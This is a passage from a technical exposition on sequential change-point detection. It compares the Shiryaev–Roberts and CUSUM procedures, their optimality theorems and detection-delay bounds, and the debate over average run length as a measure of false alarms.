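The odds that a change has happened are R multiplied by ρ, not R itself. The same readings, with an R of 205, can therefore support a posterior probability of 68% or 17%, depending on ρ. Dropping ρ makes the procedure usable without a prior, but its alarm no longer corresponds to any particular probability that a change has happened.

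The procedure also loses some speed if the change follows a geometric prior. Each observation then multiplies the odds by both its likelihood ratio and 1/(1 − ρ), but R leaves out the second factor. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that under such a prior the procedure falls short of the best possible delay even in the limit of very rare false alarms. It does achieve the best possible delay in that limit under heavy-tailed priors, which give very late changes much more probability.

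### Why a threshold of A guarantees a run length of at least A

Finding CUSUM's average run length took Siegmund's approximation or numerical work. For the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a short argument gives a lower bound.

When nothing has changed, a likelihood ratio averages exactly 1. Each value of f₁(x)/f₀(x) occurs with density f₀(x), so the average is the integral of f₁(x), and any density integrates to 1. Given the data so far, the expected next value of R is therefore

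(1 + Rₙ) × 1 = Rₙ + 1.

R grows by one per observation on average, so the expected next value of Rₙ − n always equals its present value. A process with this property is called a **martingale**.

R can be pictured as the total money, in dollars, held by gamblers in a casino. Before each observation, a new gambler arrives with one dollar, and everyone present bets all their money that the change has happened. Each observation multiplies every stake by L. After n observations, the gambler who arrived before observation k holds the product of the likelihood ratios from k to n. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so on average the gamblers hold the n dollars they brought in.

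No system for deciding when to quit makes a fair game profitable. The mathematical version of this is the optional stopping theorem, which says that, under conditions the procedure satisfies, a martingale has the same expected value at the moment of stopping as at the start. Rₙ − n starts at zero. If T is the time of the alarm, the average of R_T − T is therefore zero as well, and

average run length = average value of R at the alarm.

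The alarm comes only when R is at least A, so the average run length is at least A.

The guarantee is conservative because R usually jumps past the threshold. With A = 188, R averages about 336 at a false alarm. The argument needs only a ratio that averages 1 before the change, whatever the earlier data were, so the observations don't have to follow a normal distribution or any other particular one.

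The same bound holds for CUSUM, whose statistic is the largest of the positive terms that Shiryaev–Roberts adds up. That maximum can't exceed the sum, so if both procedures use the same threshold A on the likelihood-ratio scale, CUSUM never gives the earlier alarm, and its average run length is also at least A. The bound is much looser for CUSUM, though. A threshold of 4 on the log scale is a likelihood ratio of 54.6, which gives a bound of about 55 observations, while the true average is about 335.

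### Adding up the dates or choosing the best one

On the likelihood-ratio scale, the two recursions are nearly the same. Moustakides and colleagues write the CUSUM update as max(1, V) × L and the Shiryaev–Roberts update as (1 + R) × L, where V is the largest of the likelihood ratios for the possible starting dates, R is their sum, and L is the likelihood ratio of the new observation. When the evidence is strong, adding 1 makes little difference, so both procedures essentially multiply the old statistic by L. They differ more when the evidence is weak. If V and R are both 0.5, CUSUM starts afresh by replacing the 0.5 with 1, while the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure keeps the 0.5 and adds 1 for the new starting date.

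Because R is a sum, several starting dates that each fit the data moderately well can together make it large. At the ninth reading, the best starting date is the fifth reading, which supplies 33% of R. The third and fourth readings supply 16% each, the sixth 13% and the seventh 9%. If a change has happened and every date was equally likely beforehand, these shares are the posterior probabilities of the dates.

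The difference between the sum and the maximum matters more when the change is small. After a large change, a few readings are enough to single out one or two dates, so the sum is close to the maximum. After a small change, dozens of neighbouring dates fit almost equally well, and the sum can be many times larger than the maximum.

But CUSUM is faster if the change comes before the first observation, because R starts at zero with only one date to count and its threshold has to be higher than CUSUM's to give the same run length. Roberts found this in his 1966 simulations, which covered only immediate changes. Moustakides and colleagues compared the procedures for both immediate changes and changes after a long period of monitoring. The table gives the average delays they found, in observations, when both procedures have a run length of 500.

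| Change (standard deviations) | CUSUM, immediate change | Shiryaev–Roberts, immediate change | CUSUM, distant change | Shiryaev–Roberts, distant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 433 | 488 | 362 | 247 |
| 0.1 | 166 | 209 | 141 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 25.4 | 28.8 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure both perform worst when the change occurs at the start of monitoring. CUSUM is optimal under one worst-case measure of delay, while the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is optimal for changes that occur long after monitoring begins.

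### Optimality for a distant change

The distant change in the table occurs in a setting that Shiryaev introduced. A monitor watches for a long time, raising many false alarms and restarting from scratch after each one, before a real change occurs. *On Discovering Disorder in a Manufacturing Process. I* (Shiryaev, 1963) gives the example of a target that may appear in any one of N directions. The observer can check a sighting and resume watching if it is false, so the relevant measures are the average time between false alarms and the detection delay once the target appears.

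Pollak and Tartakovsky proved that in this setting no rule with the same average run length has a shorter average delay than the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. The result is exact for every average run length. Shiryaev had proved a similar result for Brownian motion in 1963.

Let T be the time of the alarm in a single run, E∞[T] its average when nothing changes, and Eₖ the average when ν = k. Write (T − k)⁺ for the delay, counted as zero if the alarm is false. A change that comes after many restarts can fall at any point in a run, and it is more likely to fall in a long run than in a short one. Allowing for this, the average delay is

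Σₖ Eₖ[(T − k)⁺] / E∞[T].

To show that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure makes this as small as possible, Pollak and Tartakovsky go back to the Bayesian problem with a very small ρ. Every possible change point then has a prior probability of about ρ. The probability that the alarm is genuine is about ρ × E∞[T], and the expected delay is about ρ × Σₖ Eₖ[(T − k)⁺]. The Bayesian cost is therefore roughly

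1 − ρ × {E∞[T] − c Σₖ Eₖ[(T − k)⁺]}.

Shiryaev's rule minimises this cost, so it maximises the expression in braces. As ρ goes to zero, his rule becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. No other rule with the same run length can have a smaller sum of delays, because its expression would then be larger.

The table makes the theorem look more impressive for tiny changes than it is. For a change of 0.01 standard deviations, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure takes 247 observations and CUSUM takes 362. An inspector who ignored the data and raised an alarm at every 500th observation would have an average run length of 500 and an average delay of about 250, since a distant change falls on average halfway between two alarms. Each observation carries so little information about a change this small that the likelihood ratios stay close to 1 and R stays close to n, so the procedure behaves much like that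 inspector. Its advantage over CUSUM comes mostly from spacing its false alarms evenly. For a change of 0.1 standard deviations, a delay of 129 is well below 250, so the data do help to detect the change sooner.

For a change of one standard deviation, the procedure signals 0.14 observations sooner if the change is distant and 0.89 observations later if it is immediate. On a quarterly index, that is less than two weeks sooner or nearly three months later. A run length of 500 would be 125 years, so a change that came after many false alarms would be centuries away. Such a late change is more realistic in the uses Pollak and Tartakovsky suggest, such as tracking targets or detecting intrusions in computer networks, where readings can arrive every second.

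## The limits on detection speed proved from 1971 to 1998

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has the shortest average delay for a change that comes long after monitoring begins. Someone who has no idea when the change will come may prefer a guaranteed delay that holds whenever it comes. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden defined such a guarantee and worked out roughly how short the guaranteed delay can be when false alarms are rare. In 1986 Moustakides showed that the shortest possible guaranteed delay is exactly that of the CUSUM test.

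### Lorden's worst case

No rule has the shortest delay for every change point. Lowering the alarm threshold for the 21st reading alone would speed up the detection of a change just before it. But keeping the same average run length would require raising the threshold for other readings, so changes at other times would take longer to detect. Lorden therefore judged each rule by its worst-case delay.

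He considered only rules with an average run length of at least γ. Let T be the time of the alarm. For each rule, he looked at every possible change point k and every possible history of readings before it, and took the longest average delay:

max over k and over X₁, …, Xₖ of Eₖ[(T − k)⁺ | X₁, …, Xₖ].

The average is over the readings after the change, since the condition fixes the earlier ones. Strictly, the maximum over histories is an "essential supremum", which ignores histories with probability zero. The best rule under Lorden's criterion makes this worst-case delay as short as possible.

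CUSUM's average delay is longest when the readings before the change have left the sum at zero, the lowest value it can take. In the test for a change of one standard deviation, with a reference value of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the alarm then takes 8.4 observations on average. If the sum stands at 2.7 when the change comes, as it did after the eighth reading in the earlier example, the alarm takes about 4. The sum starts at zero, so 8.4 is also the average delay for a change before the first reading. The CUSUM delays in the earlier comparison with Shewhart's chart are therefore all worst cases in Lorden's sense.

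Planning for the least favourable history makes sense because the data sometimes cause the change. For example, a machine operator might see several low readings and turn a dial too far to correct them. The mean would then rise just when the low readings have brought the sum down to zero.

(Papers differ by one observation in how they count the delay. Lorden included the observation that sets off the alarm, while Xie and colleagues leave it out.)

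### Pollak's average over histories

In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a less demanding criterion. For each change point k, he averaged the delay over all the histories in which no false alarm has yet occurred, and then took the worst k:

max over k of Eₖ[T − k | T > k].

Pollak's delay is never longer than Lorden's, because an average over histories can't exceed the maximum over them. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky prefer Pollak's criterion. They consider Lorden's too pessimistic because it takes the worst case twice, over dates and over histories.

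CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure each have the same delay under Lorden's criterion as under Pollak's, because both are slowest when the change comes before the first reading, and there is then no history to average over. The choice of criterion does affect which rule is best, because a rule that does badly after rare, unfavourable histories can still do well under Pollak's criterion.

### Why the delay grows like log γ / I

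For independent observations with known distributions, the shortest possible worst-case delay is approximately (log γ) / I when γ is very large. Lorden proved this for his criterion, and Tze Leung Lai proved in 1998 that the same lower bound holds for Pollak's.

A CUSUM test can achieve a delay of about this length. The martingale argument for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure also showed that a CUSUM test with a threshold of log γ, on the scale of log likelihood ratios, has an average run length of at least γ. After the change, the sum rises by I per observation on average, so starting from zero it needs about log γ / I observations to reach the threshold.

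No other rule can do much better, though the reason is harder to see. Suppose a rule usually detects a change within m observations. Over m observations after the change, the log likelihood ratios add up to about mI, so the series of readings that set off the alarm are typically about exp(mI) times as probable after a change as without one.

But the same series can also occur when nothing has changed, and the rule will then raise a false alarm. In any stretch of m observations, the probability of this is at least about exp(−mI). On average, then, the monitor gets through no more than about exp(mI) such stretches before a false alarm, so the average run length is at most about m × exp(mI). If it has to be at least γ, then

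mI + log m ≥ log γ.

As γ grows, log m becomes negligible next to mI, which leaves m ≥ log γ / I.

A rigorous proof has to allow for the total log likelihood ratio differing from mI. Tartakovsky, Pollak and Polunchenko (2010), in *Third-Order Asymptotic Optimality of the Generalized Shiryaev-Roberts Changepoint Detection Procedures*, do this for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a threshold of A. They take a window of (1 − ε) log A / I observations and let the total exceed its average by a factor of 1 + ε. The probability that the total in the window exceeds (1 − ε²) log A then goes to zero as A increases. The probability of an alarm in the window also goes to zero, unless R was already high when the change came. With ε = 0.1, the procedure almost never detects the change in fewer than 0.9 log A / I observations once A is large enough.

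According to the formula, false alarms can be made much rarer with only a small increase in delay. Multiplying γ by ten adds log 10, or 2.303, to log γ. For a change of one standard deviation, I is 0.5, so the delay increases by 2.303/0.5, or about 4.6 observations. For a change of half a standard deviation, I is 0.125, so the delay increases by 18.4 observations.

These increases are quite accurate at moderately large γ. When Moustakides and colleagues raised γ from 1,000 to 10,000 in their calculations, CUSUM's delay rose by 4.6 observations for the one-sigma change and by 18.1 for the half-sigma change. Xie and colleagues plot CUSUM's delay against log γ for a change of 0.75 standard deviations and get a line with a slope of about 1/I, or 3.6 observations per unit of log γ.

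### CUSUM's delay is the exact limit

Lorden had shown that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay as γ goes to infinity. Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for every γ greater than 1, the CUSUM test with an average run length of exactly γ has the shortest possible worst-case delay under Lorden's criterion among all rules with an average run length of at least γ. Ritov gave a different proof in 1990, based on decision theory.

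The theorem assumes that the observations are independent, that the monitor knows both distributions, and that some threshold gives a run length of exactly γ. Such a threshold always exists for normally distributed readings, though very short run lengths require a small change to Page's recursion. Page's test for a one-sigma change can raise an alarm only when a reading exceeds 0.5, which has a probability of 0.31 when nothing has changed, so its run length can't be between 1 and 3.2 observations. The modified version covers this range by allowing a negative threshold and letting the sum go below zero for one reading before the reset.

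The limit on detection speed is CUSUM's own delay, which is about 4.5 observations for a one-sigma change and γ = 40, by Siegmund's approximation. No other way of analysing the same readings can guarantee a shorter average delay without more frequent false alarms. This holds even for methods that don't use the true value of δ, because the theorem covers every stopping rule with a long enough run length. A shorter guaranteed delay requires either a shorter run length or more informative readings.

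The theorem doesn't make CUSUM the best rule for every purpose. For example, Pollak and Krieger asked which rule is most likely to raise the alarm at the first observation after the change. Xie and colleagues report that the answer is a version of Shewhart's chart that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio of a single reading is high enough.

### How far off log γ / I can be

At γ = 40, log γ / I gives a delay of 7.4 observations for a one-sigma change, but CUSUM's delay is only about 4.5. With one reading a quarter, the difference is almost nine months. Treating 7.4 as the limit would wrongly rule out a method with a delay of 5 observations.

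The table compares the formula with CUSUM's delay at larger values of γ, again using Siegmund's approximation and a one-sigma change.

| Average run length γ | log γ / I | CUSUM's delay | Excess of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 66% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 24.2 | 14% |

As γ grows, the difference between the formula's delay and CUSUM's delay levels off at about 3.4 observations. Their ratio approaches 1, as Lorden proved, but only because both delays keep growing. The formula comes within 5% of CUSUM's delay only when γ reaches about 3 × 10¹⁵.

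Most of the error comes from the threshold. The formula assumes a threshold of log γ, which is 3.7 when γ = 40. This guarantees the run length, but CUSUM achieves it with a threshold of only 2.0. At 0.5 per observation, the sum takes 4 observations to climb from zero to 2.0. The sum also tends to jump past the threshold, which lengthens the average delay, while the resets at zero shorten it. Together, these two effects add about 0.4 observations.

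The error in the argument for the lower bound comes from dropping log m. With a delay of 4.5 observations, log m is 1.5, which is too large to ignore when log γ is 3.7.

The formula is worse for small changes. For a change of half a standard deviation and γ = 40, it gives 29.5 observations, about three times CUSUM's 9.7. The most extreme case in the tables by Moustakides and colleagues is a change of 0.01 standard deviations with γ = 10,000. CUSUM then takes 5,637 observations, while log γ / I is about 184,000. This can't be a lower limit on the delay, because a rule that always raises an alarm at the 10,000th observation would never take longer than that.

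### Nearly optimal rules under Pollak's criterion

Moustakides's theorem doesn't settle which rule is best under Pollak's criterion, and the leading candidates are variants of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.

The original procedure is slowest to detect an immediate change, because R starts at zero and no earlier readings have raised it. Pollak's criterion measures only this slowest case, so it is worth starting R above zero, even though the threshold must then be slightly higher to keep the same run length.

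Pollak proposed drawing the starting value at random from the **quasi-stationary distribution**, which is the distribution that R settles into if no change and no alarm occur for a long time. The procedure then has the same average delay for every change point. This is promising because, if one change point had a much longer delay than the others, a procedure could usually reduce that worst-case delay by accepting longer delays at other change points.

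Pollak proved that the delay of his randomised procedure exceeds the best possible delay by an amount that shrinks to zero as γ grows, a property called **third-order** asymptotic optimality. Under **second-order** optimality, the excess stays bounded but need not shrink. Under **first-order** optimality, only the ratio of the two delays has to approach 1, so the excess can keep growing. The original Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is second-order optimal.

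The randomised procedure is awkward to use because the quasi-stationary distribution rarely has a simple formula. A simpler alternative starts R at a fixed positive number r. Tartakovsky and colleagues showed that this version is also third-order optimal if r is chosen so that the average delay is never longer than it is for a very distant change point. They could not prove that such an r always exists, but they found suitable values in numerical examples.

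In one of their examples, the readings lie between 0 and 1, and the mean falls from 2/3 to 1/3 while the variance stays the same. The information per observation is 1. The table gives the worst-case delays they calculated, along with a lower bound that applies to every rule.

| γ | log γ / I | Start at zero | Random start | Fixed start | Lower bound for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.91 | 3.41 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
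| 100 | 4.61 | 4.05 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 3.52 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.31 | 5.69 | 5.69 | 5.69 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 8.61 | 7.97 | 7.97 | 7.97 |

The lower bound on the worst delay comes from the earlier result about distant changes. A rule's worst delay can't be shorter than a weighted average of its delays over all change points. Among rules with the same run length, the original Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has the smallest such average, which equals its delay for a distant change. No rule with that run length can therefore have a shorter worst delay than this.

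In this example, the head start saves about half an observation at γ = 50 and 0.64 at γ = 10,000. The exact starting value matters little. In one calculation at γ = 100, the delay is 3.54 observations when R starts at the average of the quasi-stationary distribution and 3.52 when it starts at 1.98.

Tartakovsky and colleagues also derived a more accurate formula, which corrects log γ / I for the jump past the threshold and for the build-up of R before the change. In the example, the corrections subtract 1.24 observations. The result at γ = 10,000 is 7.97, which matches the calculated delay. At γ = 50 it is 2.67, which is too short by about a quarter of an observation, so even this formula is unreliable when false alarms are frequent.

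For a one-sigma rise in a normal mean at γ = 50, the same lower bound shows that switching from Lorden's criterion to Pollak's lowers the limit by less than half an observation. The Shiryaev–Roberts delay for a distant change is 4.4 observations, and CUSUM's worst case is about 4.8.

### A counterexample to exact optimality

Pollak's randomised procedure has the same delay for every change point, and that delay is nearly the best possible, so statisticians conjectured that the procedure was exactly optimal. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky disproved this with a counterexample that can be solved by hand.

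Before the change, the readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After it, the density of a reading x is 2x, so high readings become more common. The likelihood ratio is therefore also 2x. If the threshold A is below 2, the distribution of R no longer depends on its starting value r once the first reading has passed without an alarm. Any fixed r then gives the same average delay for every change after the first reading, and only a change before that reading can have a different average delay. Setting r = √(1 + A) − 1 makes that delay equal to the others.

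A fixed-start procedure is exactly optimal if its delay is the same for every change point. The proof again uses the lower bound from averaging, in a version that accounts for the starting value. When the delays are equal, their average is also the worst delay, so the procedure's delay equals the lower bound.

The random start does slightly worse. At γ = 2, its delay is 1.333 observations, compared with 1.316 for the best fixed start. The proof covers only run lengths up to about 2.2, so these monitors raise a false alarm about every second observation. The counterexample therefore refutes the conjecture but gives little practical reason to avoid the randomised procedure.

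It doesn't show that a fixed start is always optimal either. In 2011 Polunchenko and Tartakovsky described the general problem as unsolved and suspected that the optimal rule might need a threshold that changes over time. They also doubted that this rule was worth finding, because the existing procedures are usually so close to the lower bound.

### CUSUM against Shiryaev–Roberts

At a run length of 500, CUSUM was faster for immediate changes and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure for distant ones. The same holds at other run lengths, but the size of the difference varies with the run length. Moustakides and colleagues calculated the delays for run lengths from 50 to 10,000 by solving integral equations numerically, and checked several of them by simulation.

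| Change (standard deviations) | γ | CUSUM, immediate | Shiryaev–Roberts, immediate | CUSUM, distant | Shiryaev–Roberts, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 32.8 | 41.4 | 27.8 | 22.4 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 243 | 299 | 206 | 194 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 605 | 684 | 531 | 516 |
| 1 | 50 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

For the one-sigma change, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is 0.8 to 0.9 observations slower if the change is immediate, whatever the run length. This makes it 18% slower at γ = 50 but only 6% slower at γ = 10,000. For distant changes, it is 0.1 to 0.2 observations faster at every run length. These differences are small enough that someone monitoring for a one-sigma change could reasonably choose either procedure.

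The choice between the two procedures matters more for the smaller change. At γ = 50, CUSUM detects a change of 0.1 standard deviations almost 9 observations sooner than the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure if the change is immediate, but about 5 observations later if it occurs long after monitoring begins.

(The CUSUM figures for an immediate one-sigma change look slightly too low. At γ = 500, Moustakides and colleagues report 8.9 observations, while the values published by SAS imply about 9.2. If the Shiryaev–Roberts figures are right, its real disadvantage is closer to 0.6 observations than to 0.9.)

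In 1985 Pollak and Siegmund compared the two procedures for detecting a change in the drift of Brownian motion when false alarms are rare. They found that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure also has the shorter delay when the change comes late in a single run that has not yet produced an alarm. R can also settle down quickly. In the example with readings between 0 and 1, Tartakovsky and colleagues found that at γ = 100 the average delay had levelled off by the sixth observation.

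### Lai's extension to dependent data

All these results assume independent observations. Lai's 1998 paper extended the log γ / I limit to observations that depend on earlier ones.

The main step is to replace each likelihood ratio with a conditional one. The ratio for the nth reading is now the probability of that reading under the post-change model, given all the earlier readings, divided by its probability under the pre-change model, given the same readings. CUSUM then adds up the logarithms of these ratios as before. Xie and colleagues explain that Lai required the average of these logarithms after the change to converge to a positive constant I, and large departures from I to become rare quickly enough. Under these conditions, no rule with an average run length of at least γ can have a worst-case delay much shorter than log γ / I when γ is large, and the modified CUSUM achieves that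 delay. This holds for both Lorden's criterion and Pollak's.

A simple model shows how much dependence can change I. Suppose the readings have a variance of 1, and each one equals φ times the previous reading plus independent normal noise. Successive readings then have a correlation of φ. The best prediction of each reading is φ times the previous one, with an error variance of 1 − φ².

If the mean rises by δ, the readings go up by δ but the predictions go up by only φδ. The average prediction error therefore rises by (1 − φ)δ, apart from the first reading after the change. For normal errors, the information is the square of this rise divided by twice the variance:

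I = (1 − φ)²δ² / [2(1 − φ²)] = (δ²/2) × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

With a correlation of 0.5, I is a third of its value for independent readings. For a one-sigma change, making false alarms ten times rarer then adds about 13.8 observations to the detection delay instead of 4.6. Positively correlated readings partly repeat one another, so a run of high readings is weaker evidence that the mean has risen. With a correlation of −0.5, I is three times its value for independent readings, and the added delay falls to about 1.5 observations. A high reading would then normally be followed by a low one, so several high readings in a row are stronger evidence.

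These gains depend on knowing the correlation, and Lai's result is only asymptotic. Moustakides's exact theorem covers only independent observations, so when observations are dependent and γ is small, there is no general guarantee that CUSUM's delay is the shortest possible.

Tartakovsky and Veeravalli later proved a similar result for Shiryaev's Bayesian problem, in which the change has a probability ρ of happening before each observation. If the probability of a false alarm may not exceed α, Xie and colleagues give the shortest average delay, for very small α, as

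|log α| / (I + |log(1 − ρ)|).

The prior acts like extra information in each observation. When ρ = 0.01, it adds only 0.01 to I, compared with the 0.5 that a one-sigma change provides.

This formula can underestimate the delay at realistic error rates, whereas log γ / I overestimates it in the normal examples above. At the false-alarm probability of 0.56% in the earlier simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee, the formula gives a delay of 10.2 observations instead of 13.9. With ρ = 0.01 the change is improbable at first, so detecting it takes enough evidence to overcome those low odds as well as to meet the false-alarm limit. The formula leaves out this fixed amount of extra evidence, which becomes negligible only when α is extremely small.

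## The dispute over average run length as a measure of false alarms

Lorden and Moustakides considered only rules with an average run length of at least γ. In 2008 Yajun Mei asked whether the average run length is always an informative measure of false alarms. The journal *Sequential Analysis* published his article with replies from other statisticians, including Alexander Tartakovsky.

### A large average with frequent false alarms

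A few very long runs can make the average run length large. Suppose an analyst monitoring a quarterly index tosses a coin at the first observation and raises an alarm immediately if it lands heads, or at the 79th observation if it lands tails. The average run length is (1 + 79)/2 = 40 observations, or ten years. A CUSUM test for a one-sigma change with a threshold of 2 has about the same average. But the coin toss gives a false alarm in the first quarter 50% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the CUSUM test.

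The coin rule fails Lorden's criterion because of its long delays. It is harder to rule out a version in which the analyst runs a CUSUM test with an average run length of 79 after tails. The overall average is still 40 observations, and the worst average delay is about 5.6 observations, compared with 4.5 for an ordinary CUSUM test. By these two measures the rule is only a little worse than CUSUM, although half its users get a false alarm immediately.

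Mei showed that the average can mislead even without a coin toss, when the baseline is uncertain and the analyst assigns a probability to each possible baseline. Suppose the mean before the change is equally likely to be 0 or −1, and the analyst uses the same CUSUM test. By Siegmund's approximation, the average run length is 39 observations if the mean is 0 and about 2,960 if it is −1. The overall average is 1,500 observations, or 375 years, but there is a 50% chance that false alarms will occur about once every ten years on average.

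The average can even be infinite. Suppose the baseline could also be −2, −3 and so on, with each value half as probable as the one before. Each step down makes the run length more than 70 times as long but only halves the probability, so the sum that gives the overall average diverges. The test still detects a rise to a mean of 1 within about 4.4 observations on average, even in the worst case. In a problem like this, such a test meets the requirement of an average run length of at least γ, however large γ is.

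Averaging the false-alarm rates instead of the run lengths gives a more useful number. With the two equally likely baselines, the average rate is one false alarm per 77 observations. Mei proposed the expected false alarm rate, which Schmid and Knoth (2008) used to compare control charts in their *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"*. In another reply, Chan and Lai offered a Bayesian alternative to Mei's treatment of the unknown baseline.

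The problem also affects simple control charts. *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025) analyses charts whose limits come from a finite set of earlier readings. Suppose an inspector has 20 independent baseline readings and raises an alarm at the first new reading that is higher than all of them. If nothing has changed, the probability of no alarm in the first n new readings is 20/(20 + n), because the highest of all 20 + n readings must be one of the first 20. The chance of a false alarm within 20 new readings is therefore 50%. Yet the average run length is infinite, because it is the sum of 20/(20 + n) over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which grows without limit.

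### The defence: run lengths are nearly exponential

Tartakovsky agreed that Mei had raised a serious problem with using the average run length when observations are not independent and identically distributed. For independent observations with known distributions, however, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky consider the measure acceptable because it determines the probability of a false alarm in any period.

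The reason is that when nothing has changed, every Wald test in the chain that makes up a CUSUM test has the same small probability of ending in a false alarm, whatever happened in the earlier ones. The number of tests before a false alarm therefore follows a geometric distribution, like the number of throws before a die shows a six. If false alarms are rare, the number of observations follows nearly the same pattern, and

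P(false alarm within t observations) ≈ 1 − exp(−t/γ).

With an average run length of ten years, the exponential approximation gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%, for a false alarm within three years. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* that this approximation becomes exact in the limit of large γ for a class of procedures that includes CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. At γ = 40, it slightly overstates the risk in the first few observations, because the CUSUM sum starts at zero and takes time to build up.

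*Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) examines a chart that uses an exponentially weighted moving average to detect changes in variance. The chart's limits give a 25% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 observations, which corresponds to an average run length of 3,476 observations under the exponential formula. The paper calculates a similar average, about 3,450, when the inspector knows the normal variance. When the inspector has to estimate the variance, the average is about 6,800 for the same 25% chance. Applying the exponential formula to that average would give only a 14% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 observations.

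Doctors could use the approximation to judge whether alarms are more frequent than chance would produce. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) examined blood tests from heart attack patients. One threshold had an average run length of 180 measurements, so about 28% of patients should have had a false alarm within 60 measurements if their potassium never changed. Of the patients who survived, 39% had an alarm. With a stricter threshold, the expected figure was 5% and the actual figure was 23%. The paper concludes that potassium levels change in survivors too, though usually by less than in patients who die. But the same excess could appear if the model of normal potassium were wrong, for example by understating ordinary variation.

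Dependence between observations can weaken the defence. A rule with a 5% chance of an alarm at each observation has an average run length of 20 if the observations are independent. But if the alarm always sounds exactly once in the first 20 observations, and is equally likely to sound at each of them, the average is 10.5. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that no form of dependence can make the average shorter than this. If the chance of an alarm at each observation is α, the lower limit is 1/(2α) + 1/2.

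### Limiting false alarms within a window

For dependent data, Tartakovsky prefers to limit the probability of a false alarm in any window of m observations, given that none has occurred before the window begins. If T is the time of the alarm and no change ever happens, the requirement is

P(k < T ≤ k + m | T > k) ≤ α for every k.

The coin rule fails this test whenever α is below 50%, because its chance of a false alarm at the first observation is already 50%.

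In 1998 Lai had proposed a weaker version, reviewed in *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), that leaves out the condition that no false alarm has yet occurred. For a quarterly index, setting m = 12 and α = 5% limits the probability of a false alarm in any three years to 5%. An analyst who chose an alarm date at random from the first 240 observations would satisfy Lai's version, since each window of 12 has a 12/240, or 5%, chance of containing that date. But if there had been no alarm in the first 228 observations, one would be certain in the next 12. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) uses a similar example to show that the conditional version is stricter.

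They also prove that any rule satisfying the conditional version has an average run length of at least

1 + m(1/α − 1).

The probability of getting through each window without a false alarm is at least 1 − α, which sets a lower bound on the average run length. For m = 12 and α = 5%, the bound is 229 observations. A long average run length doesn't guarantee a low probability of a false alarm in each window, since the coin rule can have any average run length if the wait after tails is long enough.

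If run lengths are exponential, a 5% chance of a false alarm in three years requires a γ of about 234 observations. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM test for a one-sigma change then has an average delay of 7.6 observations. At γ = 40, the delay was 4.5 and the three-year risk was 26%. Reducing the risk from 26% to 5% adds a little over nine months to the delay.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) gives an exact result for windows of one observation. If the chance of a false alarm at each observation, given no earlier alarm, never exceeds 1/γ, and the average run length is exactly γ, then the run length must be exactly geometric. There is no room for a high risk in some periods and a low risk in others. (The paper concerns e-detectors, which control the average run length without fully specified distributions.)

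Sokolov and colleagues want to limit false alarms within a time window partly because some changes don't last. If a missile will reach its target in a minute, an alarm after two minutes is useless. So they also replace the average delay with the probability of detecting the change within a fixed time.

### Limiting false alarms over the whole future

A still stricter requirement limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Pocock limited this probability for clinical trials with a fixed number of looks at the data, but monitoring with no planned end requires dividing the permitted risk over an unlimited period. Bock (2007), in *Consequences of using the probability of a false alarm*, compares how promptly alarms occur under this approach and under a fixed average run length.

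A rule that limits the risk of ever raising a false alarm cannot detect changes equally fast forever. By the argument for the log γ / I limit, a rule with a usual delay of m has at least about an exp(−mI) chance of a false alarm in every m observations, so it will eventually raise one if monitoring never ends. To keep the total risk below 5%, the rule has to require more and more evidence as time passes.

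The casino example from the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure allows us to estimate the cost. A gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game has at most a 1/A chance of ever holding A dollars. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler who arrived before observation k reaches 20k(k + 1) dollars. The chances for all the gamblers add up to at most 5%, because the sum of 1/[k(k + 1)] over all k is 1. If the change comes just before observation k, the delay is about

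log[20k(k + 1)] / I.

For a one-sigma change, the delay is 7.4 observations if k = 1, 21 if k = 40 and 30 if k = 400. With quarterly data, a change after ten years would take more than five years to detect. A CUSUM test with an average run length of ten years would take just over one year, however late the change came. Dividing the 5% differently would change the delays, but they would still grow without limit.

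### Choosing γ from the costs of error

If the monitor restarts after each alarm, the long-run number of false alarms per year depends only on the average run length, whatever the distribution of individual run lengths. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky therefore interpret the average run length in this setting as the mean time between false alarms. That makes it the right quantity for calculating long-run costs, but it is little help in estimating the risk of a false alarm in the next three years.

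Suppose real changes come about once every five years and false alarms about once every ten. Over 30 years, there are about six alarms for real changes and three false ones, so roughly two alarms in three follow a real change. This assumes that every real change produces one alarm, after which the analyst adopts the new baseline. If real changes came only once every 20 years, about one alarm in three would follow a real change under the same rule. A reader therefore can't judge from γ alone how much to trust an alarm.

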